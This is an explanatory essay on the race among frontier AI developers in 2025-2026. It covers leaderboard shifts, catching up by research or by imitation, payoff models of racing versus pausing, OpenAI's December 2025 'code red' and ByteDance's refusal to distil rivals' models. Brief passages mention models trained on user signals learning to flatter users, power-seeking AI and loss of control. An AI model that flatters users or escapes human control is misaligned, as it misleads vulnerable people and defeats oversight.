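# Competition between frontier AI developers: catching up by research or by imitation, and what it does to safety

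## Leaders, trailing developers and the ways to close a gap

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds systems at or near that level. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company whose best model is at the frontier is the leader, and a company trying to catch up is a trailing developer.

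Companies at the frontier often say that they cannot slow down, even to make their systems safer, because a rival would pass them. How true this is depends on whether the rival would make its own discoveries or copy the leader's, because the two threaten the leader in different ways.

### Who leads in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted ranking based on its Intelligence Index, which combines the test results into a score from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62, five more than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon follows with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4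 Neon*, 2026).

These margins are thin, and they depend on how much reasoning users set a model to do before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. One step lower, the top models tie at 62. The maximum setting also costs about $26.50 per task in the index, compared with $6.44 for Neon.

The order also depends on the measure used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but finds it poor at software engineering. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks and has no upper limit. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and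 GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on that index. An overall ranking can hide differences in particular skills. In the previous generation, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic and OpenAI share the frontier in late 2026, with Google very close behind.

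The gaps are wider below these three. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record on Epoch's index at 162.5, while the best models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba scored 157.3 and 156.4, and those from Meta and xAI scored about 154. Several trailing developers, most of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in late October that the best model from this group, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, compared with 58 for the leader, though Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights.

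### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

In many of those cases a company broke its own record, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows the record passing from one company to another nine times in the same period.

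| Date | New leader | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
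| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a new lead, so some of these changes are smaller than the measurement error. Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and in another edition of the same index GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead. OpenAI led for roughly four-fifths of the time between the first change and the last, and neither of Google's two leads lasted a month.

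More companies were competing at the top in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI regained first place in Epoch's ranking with GPT-6 Astra. Google returned to the top three at the end of that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), after more than seven months without a model above its small, fast "Flash" class. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had displaced it by the end of October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026), a German news report, and Anthropic then regained the lead with Fable 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates that last release to 9 November, so the leading company changed twice in about two weeks. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes a similar contest for revenue from business customers, in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI by the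 spring and OpenAI closed in again in April with GPT-5.5.

The lead in Epoch's index has changed hands often since GPT-4 appeared, but only among three companies. These changes are good evidence about the prospects of a trailing developer like Google, which has the means to return to the front after a bad half-year, but rather poor evidence about a company that has never led and has far less to spend.

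### How developers build a frontier model

These companies differ mainly in compute, the computing power they use to run experiments, train models and serve users. Researchers usually measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations involved.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a vast body of text. After each error, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model learns grammar, facts and much of the structure of reasoning this way. Pre-training takes large numbers of chips working together for weeks or months. Epoch estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total for GPT-5 and about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as many, for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though some of Epoch's estimates are little better than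 informed guesses.

Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or code that must pass a test, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. Developers used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Frontier progress sped up that year, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The method needs many automatically scored tasks, and every attempt uses compute, including the failed ones. There are few public figures on how a training run is divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

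Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, reports that most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments rather than to the training run that produces the finished model. Most new ideas fail, and one that works in a small model may still fail in a large one, so researchers have to test ideas at several sizes. A company could hope to avoid these experiments by learning what works from someone else.

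### Three routes to the frontier

The same essay discusses what a developer can do when its rivals have ten times more compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer with so much less compute has to get more capability from each unit of it, and Epoch AI distinguishes three ways to do this.

A trailing developer can catch up through original research, by finding better algorithms and data faster than the leader does. Being short of compute may help a little, since it pushes researchers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a company risking a huge training run has reason to stay with proven methods. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek, which devised a form of the attention mechanism that needs less memory and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute.

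A trailing developer can also replicate the leader's innovations by rebuilding its methods from publications, hints, hired staff or simply the knowledge that a result is possible. Epoch AI compares the effect of that knowledge to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that a result is possible, others put serious effort into it. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of o1.

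A trailing developer can also put many questions to a rival's stronger model and train on the answers, which the industry calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Replication and distillation together make up imitation, since both draw on what someone else has already found.

Epoch AI holds that original research is the only one of the three routes that gives a trailing developer a chance of overtaking the leader. A company that replicates a method ends up with something the leader already has. Even if it understood the method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Distillation has a similar limit, because the answers reflect the abilities of the model that wrote them, and the leader may not sell access to its best model.

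Imitation can help a company overtake the leader, because a company that has nearly caught up needs only a modest discovery to go ahead, while one far behind needs a very large one. A developer could also, in principle, copy every method and pass the leader by using more compute, without discovering anything. But more compute does not guarantee a lead. By Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for both models, xAI's Grok 4 used over seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher.

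All three routes require compute. Original research uses it for experiments. Replication does too, because a hint about a rival's method usually leaves the details to be worked out, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company that distils will probably have to run its own reinforcement learning as well if it wants a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. A technique also narrows the gap only if it helps the trailing developer more than the leader. If both get twice as much out of each chip, a tenfold gap between them stays the same. Epoch AI doubts that all three routes together can make up for a gap of that size.

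### Lag and catch-up time

People who say that one company is "six months behind" another may mean either of two things. The Substack essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the lag, a backward-looking measure of how long ago the frontier was where the trailing developer is now, from catch-up time, a forward-looking measure of how long the leader could halt before the trailing developer caught up. We can calculate the lag from past scores, but nobody can observe catch-up time in advance, because it depends on how fast the trailing developer will move.

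Suppose that the leader has gained one point a month on some index and that a trailing developer is six points behind. The leader was at the trailing developer's present level six months ago, so the lag is six months. Now the leader halts. If the trailing developer gains half a point a month, because it has less compute, it needs twelve months to draw level. If it gains two points a month, because copying spares it the failed experiments, it needs three. In general:

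catch-up time = lag × (leader's past pace ÷ trailing developer's future pace)

Lag and catch-up time are equal only when both developers progress at the same pace. If the trailing developer is slower, a short lag can go with a long catch-up time. Catch-up time is the relevant measure for a leader considering whether it can pause without losing its lead.

The formula leaves out the possibility that the trailing developer's pace may depend on the leader. A company that relies on imitation can quickly close the gap with a leader that has halted, but it then runs out of things to copy and may not overtake the leader. A company with a working programme of original research does not face this limit. Two rivals with the same catch-up time could therefore pose different threats.

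Outsiders can usually compare only the models that companies have made public, so a lag measured from release dates can also miss a developer's internal head start. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access to a version from 24 February, about six weeks earlier.

The argument that no company can risk slowing down raises two questions. Do trailing developers expect to catch up by research or by imitation? And how does that expectation change what they and the leader stand to gain by racing, and how much each is willing to invest in safety? Safety investment here means the money, staff, compute and time used to make a system safe rather than to make it more capable or release it sooner.

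## The argument that competition leaves developers no choice but to race

The companies' claim that they cannot slow down is the conclusion of an argument. In its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. Being first is worth a great deal. The developer with the best model attracts the customers and the capital that pay for the next one, and it may one day gain an advantage that nobody can take away.
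2. Rivals are close behind, so a developer that slows down will soon lose its place.
3. No developer can stop the others. If one holds back, the rest will build the same systems anyway.
4. Holding back therefore costs a company its position and protects nobody.

The argument doesn't require developers to be greedy or reckless. A company that cared only about safety could accept all four steps and decide to race, because dropping out would leave it little say in how the technology develops.

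The first two steps are in tension, however. OpenAI and Google have each lost first place on Epoch AI's index and won it back. If a company can lose the lead and regain it within months, holding it in any one month cannot be worth much. For being first to matter as much as the argument requires, either the leader's advantage must grow over time or the race must have a finish line.

The third step is also weaker for a delay than for a permanent stop. Suppose the leader's nearest rival is three months behind and advances as fast as the leader did. If the leader halts, nobody will go beyond its present level for about three months, so its restraint protects people for that long. In late 2026, the top three developers are so close that any one of them could delay further advances only briefly by halting.

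### Four reasons for racing

Developers and officials disagree about what makes being first so valuable. The most ordinary answer is money. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the two were racing to go public. But he told CNBC that there was "a race to deliver the best technology and build the best business", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Losing that race would be hard on OpenAI's finances. The company had raised more than $185 billion since 2015, was not close to making a profit and would reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029, according to Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). If customers leave for a better model, investors have less reason to pay for the chips OpenAI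 needs to train its next one.

This pressure is real, but developers still have some choice. In the same fortnight as the filings, both companies released new flagship models and published papers calling for a global slowdown (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing because of safety concerns, although Curry (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that this could give Anthropic more room for its own. A listing may well increase the pressure, because listed companies face revenue comparisons every quarter. Anthropic's filing was public by late October, and Forlini (2026) soon compared the two companies' revenue in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*.

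Some people fear that the losers of the race could never catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a blunt statement of this fear, Donald Trump's claim of September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The fear makes most sense if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Even then, the leader's advantage might not last, and the paper mentions analysts who expect espionage to make it short-lived.

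Developers also say it is better for them to lead than for a less careful rival to. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. But any company can believe that it is the careful one. OpenAI and Anthropic each joined the race partly to make it safer, and in doing so gave the existing developers another rival.

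The remaining reason is competition with China. On 8 June 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the US agency that approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He had made similar arguments while in office. At Davos in January he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" (Fortune, 2026), and in June 2025 he put China three to six months behind (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). His estimate of the American lead had grown over the year, but he drew the same conclusion from both figures.

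Sacks's figure measures how far ahead America is, not how long a rival would take to catch up. He also treats all delays alike. If a regulator took a month to approve each model, a developer could train the next one in the meantime. America's lead in released models might fall from six months to five, but it need not keep shrinking. A rule that slowed development itself would reduce the lead further with every month it remained in force.

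Competition with China also does not explain why American companies race each other. If Anthropic paused, OpenAI or Google would take the lead long before a Chinese company could. A government worried only about China could therefore slow all its developers slightly and still keep the national lead, but a company that paused alone would lose customers and revenue to its rivals.

### The fear of being caught and the fear of being left behind

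A leading developer fears that others will catch up, while a trailing developer fears that it never will. Both fears are reasons to hurry, but they rest on opposite beliefs about how easily a developer can close a gap.

The leader's fear makes sense if catching up is easy, and imitation is the usual explanation of why it might be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes America's lead over China as "real but shrinking", and calls distillation a cheap shortcut past years of expensive research. But a leader whose rivals catch up by imitation gains little by speeding up, because every stronger model gives them something better to copy. If rivals depend heavily on copying, making it harder would do more good, and they would also be less likely to overtake a leader that slowed down.

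The trailing developer's fear makes sense if catching up is hard and getting harder. The leader might earn enough from customers to buy more compute for experiments than any rival could match, or its AI systems might begin to do research faster than a rival's human staff. The trailing developer would then have good reason to spend heavily on original research before the gap grows too wide. But a leader that is hard to catch has time to spare, and could spend some of it on safety.

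So the facts that justify one fear tend to weaken the other. Both fears can be justified at once only if catching up is easy now but will become nearly impossible later, for example once AI systems can do most AI research. A leader would then fear being overtaken just before the order becomes fixed, and a trailing developer would fear catching up too late. The strongest case for racing depends on such a threshold, and nobody knows whether it exists or where it lies.

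### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI faced both fears at the end of 2025. It had kept a clear lead for more than two years after releasing ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *Can OpenAI respond after Google closes artificial intelligence tech gap?* (Metz and Isaac, 2025), but that lead was now gone. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later (SlashGear, *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?*).

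Gemini 3 took first place on nearly every benchmark, but how Google built it may have worried OpenAI more. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, report that Google credited part of the improvement to pre-training. Many people in the industry thought developers had already got most of the possible gains from this stage. Many of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs in 2025 were also rumoured to have produced nothing better than its earlier models. Google had shown that further gains were possible, but OpenAI still had to work out how to achieve them.

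Google was catching up commercially too. Its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users by the autumn, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT was still well ahead with more than 800 million a week, although visits to its website fell in November. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market among business customers, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the estimate. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models overtook OpenAI's in raw performance, it would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling access to its models to programmers at other companies.

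Altman's first response was fairly calm. In a November memo, reported by The Information and summarized by The Decoder, he warned staff to expect "temporary economic headwinds" and praised Google's work on pre-training. OpenAI was developing a model, codenamed Shallotpeat, to fix faults in its own pre-training. Altman planned to catch up through original research, and he wanted the company to make "very ambitious bets" even if they left it behind for a while. The Decoder suggests that these bets probably included automating AI research.

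In a more urgent memo on Monday 1 December, he declared a "code red" and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he freed up staff by putting off work on Pulse, a personal assistant, as well as on ads and on agents that would help users with shopping and health. OpenAI had been counting on some of these projects for income. Altman was evidently more afraid of falling behind on ChatGPT's quality than of earning less in the short term.

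A later report, Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, goes further and relays the Journal's claim that Altman had told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video generator Sora. This is hard to reconcile with the November memo, in which he asked most researchers to stay focused on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Another later report, Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, says only that OpenAI "may have to pause" its pursuit of AGI. The evidence that OpenAI changed its long-term research is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it put ChatGPT first.

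OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites a report by The Verge that the company had moved the release up from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the timing. Her colleagues added that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, as Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Both accounts may be largely true, because a company can finish a model before a code red and then release it sooner than planned.

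The new model matched or beat human experts in 70.9% of cases on OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Altman had also written that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. When SlashGear checked after the release, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and ChatGPT eighth.

None of these journalists reported that OpenAI had cancelled or shortened a safety test. Simo said that the company released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 did better on nearly every aspect of safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Outsiders could not easily check these assurances.

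Tangermann worries more specifically about the memo's call for "better use of user signals", because a model trained on what users like can learn to flatter them, which may be dangerous for people prone to delusions. Competition could plausibly make a product less safe in this way, but he was writing before GPT-5.2's release and could not know how it would behave. The code red is good evidence that a large company can redirect its staff within weeks in response to a rival's model, but it does little to show that OpenAI lowered its safety standards to do so.

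Altman's reported motto was "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen", and OpenAI had already declared code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Google had declared one after ChatGPT appeared. Each company treated the other's success as an emergency, which fits the argument that they had no choice but to race. But in December 2025 OpenAI risked losing customers and revenue, and it could choose which projects to delay.

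### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think that developers have no choice often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. R is each player's payoff if both cooperate, and P is the payoff if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

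T > R > P > S

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the argument about AI, cooperating means pausing and defecting means racing.

Whether the race has this structure depends on what developers stand to win and lose. Imagine two developers with an equal chance of winning if both race. W is what the winner gains, L is what the loser loses, and D is the harm that each suffers in a catastrophe. The probability that the winner's system causes a catastrophe is p. If both pause, nothing happens and R is 0. The other payoffs are:

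T = (1 − p)W − pD

P = ½(1 − p)(W − L) − pD

S = −(1 − p)L − pD

A developer gains by racing against a rival that has paused only if T is greater than 0, which means that:

p < W ÷ (W + D)

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided there is some risk of catastrophe and losing is at least as bad as winning is good. Above it, each developer would rather pause if the other does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

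If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. L does not appear in the formula, so a greater fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the payoffs when W and L are both 1 and D is 9.

| Outcome | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One races while the other pauses: payoff to the one that races (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
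| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| One races while the other pauses: payoff to the one that pauses (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Defenders of racing can reply that a stag hunt does not guarantee a pause. P is greater than S in both columns, so a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. Pausing is the better choice only if the developer thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, or about 81% likely when the risk is 12%. Companies and governments would therefore need ways to check what their rivals are doing. They might also need to include more than two developers, since a pause by two achieves little if a third carries on. Some political will may exist, however. Even Sacks thought before Trump's trip to China that the two countries might agree on something, according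 to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

Another reply is that a clear leader may not want a mutual pause. If one developer in the example has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, it expects to gain 0.12 from a race and nothing from a pause. It would therefore refuse a pause that a trailing developer would welcome.

Agreement is also harder when each developer believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each puts the risk at 5% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. Each then expects to gain 0.50 by racing against a rival that has paused, so both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot both be the safer one, and if the true risk is 20% whichever of them wins, their beliefs have led them to reject a pause that would have benefited both.

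### A catastrophe that nobody would escape

The model holds the risk of catastrophe fixed, but racing may increase it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI carries three dangers: a country could lose the race, the race could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the systems they are building. Losing control would harm the winner as much as the loser, and a race makes it more likely by encouraging companies to neglect safety and governments to relax the rules.

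This can change what a developer should do even when it is sure that its rival will race. If the values in the table stay the same, but the risk is 5% when one developer races alone and 20% when both do, a developer that pauses while its rival races gets −1.40, compared with −1.80 if it joins in. Pausing is then the better response, because the rival has more time to be careful. This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. One company's restraint makes everyone safer in this case, which contradicts the final step of the argument for racing.

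The strength of this objection depends on how large the risk is, and people disagree sharply about that. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They accept that it is uncertain whether such a system would come into conflict with humans. Sacks thinks there is "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe and compares the concern to a moral panic, although he called Anthropic's Mythos model "at the level of a cyber weapon". Someone who puts the risk close to zero will not change course because of a payoff table, but they also cannot defend racing on the ground that a careless rival might cause a disaster.

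Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is currently racing for superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could prompt China to start racing by acting as though the race had already begun.

### Who benefits from the argument

Some critics point out that the people who warn most loudly about China tend to gain from the policies they recommend. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that also publishes on AI risk, gives two examples. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that China is "nanoseconds" behind, and he proposes selling more Nvidia chips there. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, and the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. He says ethics officials approved his position.

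An argument can be right even if the person making it benefits from it. Huang's policy has a rationale that does not depend on Nvidia's profits: Chinese developers who use American chips will keep relying on American technology. People who call for restraint may have interests too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its progress to a speed that safety work could match. Anthropic was near the front and might keep its position if everyone slowed down together.

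The inconsistency of people who make this argument is a more serious problem than their self-interest. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, much of it through data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anyone who believes that every month of the American lead matters has a strong reason to support restricting that supply, which would lengthen the lead without requiring any American developer to cut its safety testing.

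## The case for overtaking through original research

Supporters of original research argue that imitation can at best bring a trailing developer level with the leader. They also argue that scarce compute encourages efficient methods, and that a trailing developer risks less existing business by trying something new.

AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares imitation in AI with the Soviet chip industry. Soviet officials told their engineers to copy an American microchip exactly, and the historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that this policy kept the country permanently in second place. The comparison has limits, since a company can rebuild a training method much faster than a country can build a chip factory. But Chinese models seem to follow a similar pattern. The newsletter estimates that Chinese equivalents appear four to six months after each important American release.

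Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves that people often put China a year or two behind the United States, but that "the real gap is the difference between imitation and originality" (translated in UTS, 2025). He thought Chinese companies had enough capital but too little confidence. Still, he called innovation "expensive and inefficient" and pointed to the money OpenAI had burned (CGTN, 2025).

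Liang could afford some waste. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work, and the company put basic technology ahead of commercial products. By July 2026 he was meeting outside investors. Minutes of one four-hour meeting leaked, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes from them that he still cared more about his vision for the technology than about commercial trends.

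### ByteDance's ban on distillation

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has put original research ahead of short-term competitiveness. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed, the company's AI research division, not to improve its models by distilling other companies' models, even if rivals pulled ahead for a while. According to a paraphrase from the Chinese outlet LatePost, relayed by AI Under Heaven, he reasoned that ByteDance could keep narrowing the gap by distilling Claude but would struggle to get ahead that way.

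The policy predates the speech. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a report by the journalist Luo Yihang, who traces it to April 2023, when ByteDance began checking how its staff used OpenAI's GPT models and told them to keep GPT's answers out of its training data. ByteDance later compared its own models' answers with GPT's, partly to find out whether its data labellers had secretly used GPT.

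Seed's researchers challenged the rule at least three times. They objected after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and again about a year later, when American developers were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. The fiercest debate followed the release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot, a much smaller company. Some researchers then proposed distilling only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without opening accounts with a rival, but Zhang refused that too. Seed may still distil its own models. TechNode (2026) cautions that the first report of Zhang's speech did not describe a company-wide ban on every form of distillation.

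Accounts of Zhang's motive differ. The Information, which broke the story, cited people close to ByteDance who said one reason was the company's difficult history with the American government over TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok carried "almost zero" weight. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff in August that talk of outside pressure was speculation and that the company wanted to build solid technical foundations for AGI, according to 第一财经's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026).

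The early date of the rule supports Luo's account, because Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers came almost three years later. But it doesn't settle the matter, because ByteDance already had reason to avoid trouble in Washington after the US Congress questioned TikTok's chief executive in March 2023.

Zhu Wenjia, who helps run post-training (the work on a model after pre-training) at ByteDance, gave a fuller explanation in a speech on 3 December 2026, published in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but objected that it hides how good the pre-training was, which is what a developer most needs to know. A team that adds a large amount of distilled data late in training quickly gets a better model, but doesn't learn how to build the next one. Zhu also expects distillation to lose value as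 models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read.

The point about hidden feedback is plausible, although a team could avoid part of the problem by testing its model before adding distilled data. Zhu's forecast about unreadable reasoning is harder to assess, and it gives developers no reason to avoid distillation while it still works.

So far ByteDance has mostly seen the disadvantages of refusing to distil. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation now have better models than ByteDance. Some ByteDance employees see the refusal as one reason its language models lag, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*, which cites The Information. Liang Rubo admitted in August that the gap with the best foreign models had widened somewhat, according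 to 銀杏科技's *这一次，张一鸣为何亲自发声？* (2026), and Zhu still called it fairly large in December.

Zhang expected these setbacks, so they do not refute the policy, but they make it hard to judge. A developer that is learning to lead can look the same for years as one that is falling behind. ByteDance's best evidence for the policy is its highly regarded Seedance 2.0 video generator, which, according to Luo, it trained on large numbers of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips.

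ByteDance can also afford to wait longer than most developers. Bloomberg reported in May that it was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027 (cited in 邓 and 张, 2026, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*). A start-up might run out of money during the same delay.

### What the leader has to lose

Economists have a more general reason to expect discoveries from companies that are not in the lead. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because part of the new profit only replaces what the monopolist was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

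Suppose the leader earns 60 from its current models and a trailing developer earns 10. A new method would make all existing models worthless and earn 100 for whoever found it. The leader would gain 40 by finding it, and the trailing developer would gain 90. If the research costs 50, only the trailing developer has a reason to pay for it.

Jennifer Reinganum extended the argument in 1983 to a race in which both companies invest and neither knows when it will succeed. If the discovery is large enough for the winner to take the whole market, the leader invests less than its challenger. The leader earns its current profits until one of them succeeds, so speeding up its own research also ends those profits sooner.

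But a leader that expects a rival to succeed soon will expect to lose its present profits anyway, so it should not compare the discovery with them. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the leader can then have a stronger motive than the rival to make the discovery. The table uses a modified version of the example, in which the new method is better than the old one but does not make it worthless.

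| | Leader | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit now | 60 | 10 |
| Profit if it makes the discovery | 100 | 55 |
| Profit if its rival makes the discovery | 30 | 5 |
| Gain compared with the present | 40 | 45 |
| Gain compared with losing to the rival | 70 | 50 |

Winning improves the trailing developer's current position slightly more than the leader's. But the difference between winning and losing to a rival is much larger for the leader, because winning lets it keep a market that it would otherwise have to share.

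The replacement effect is probably weak among frontier developers. A record-setting model typically keeps its lead for only a few weeks, so a company would gain little by holding back a better model to protect its current one.

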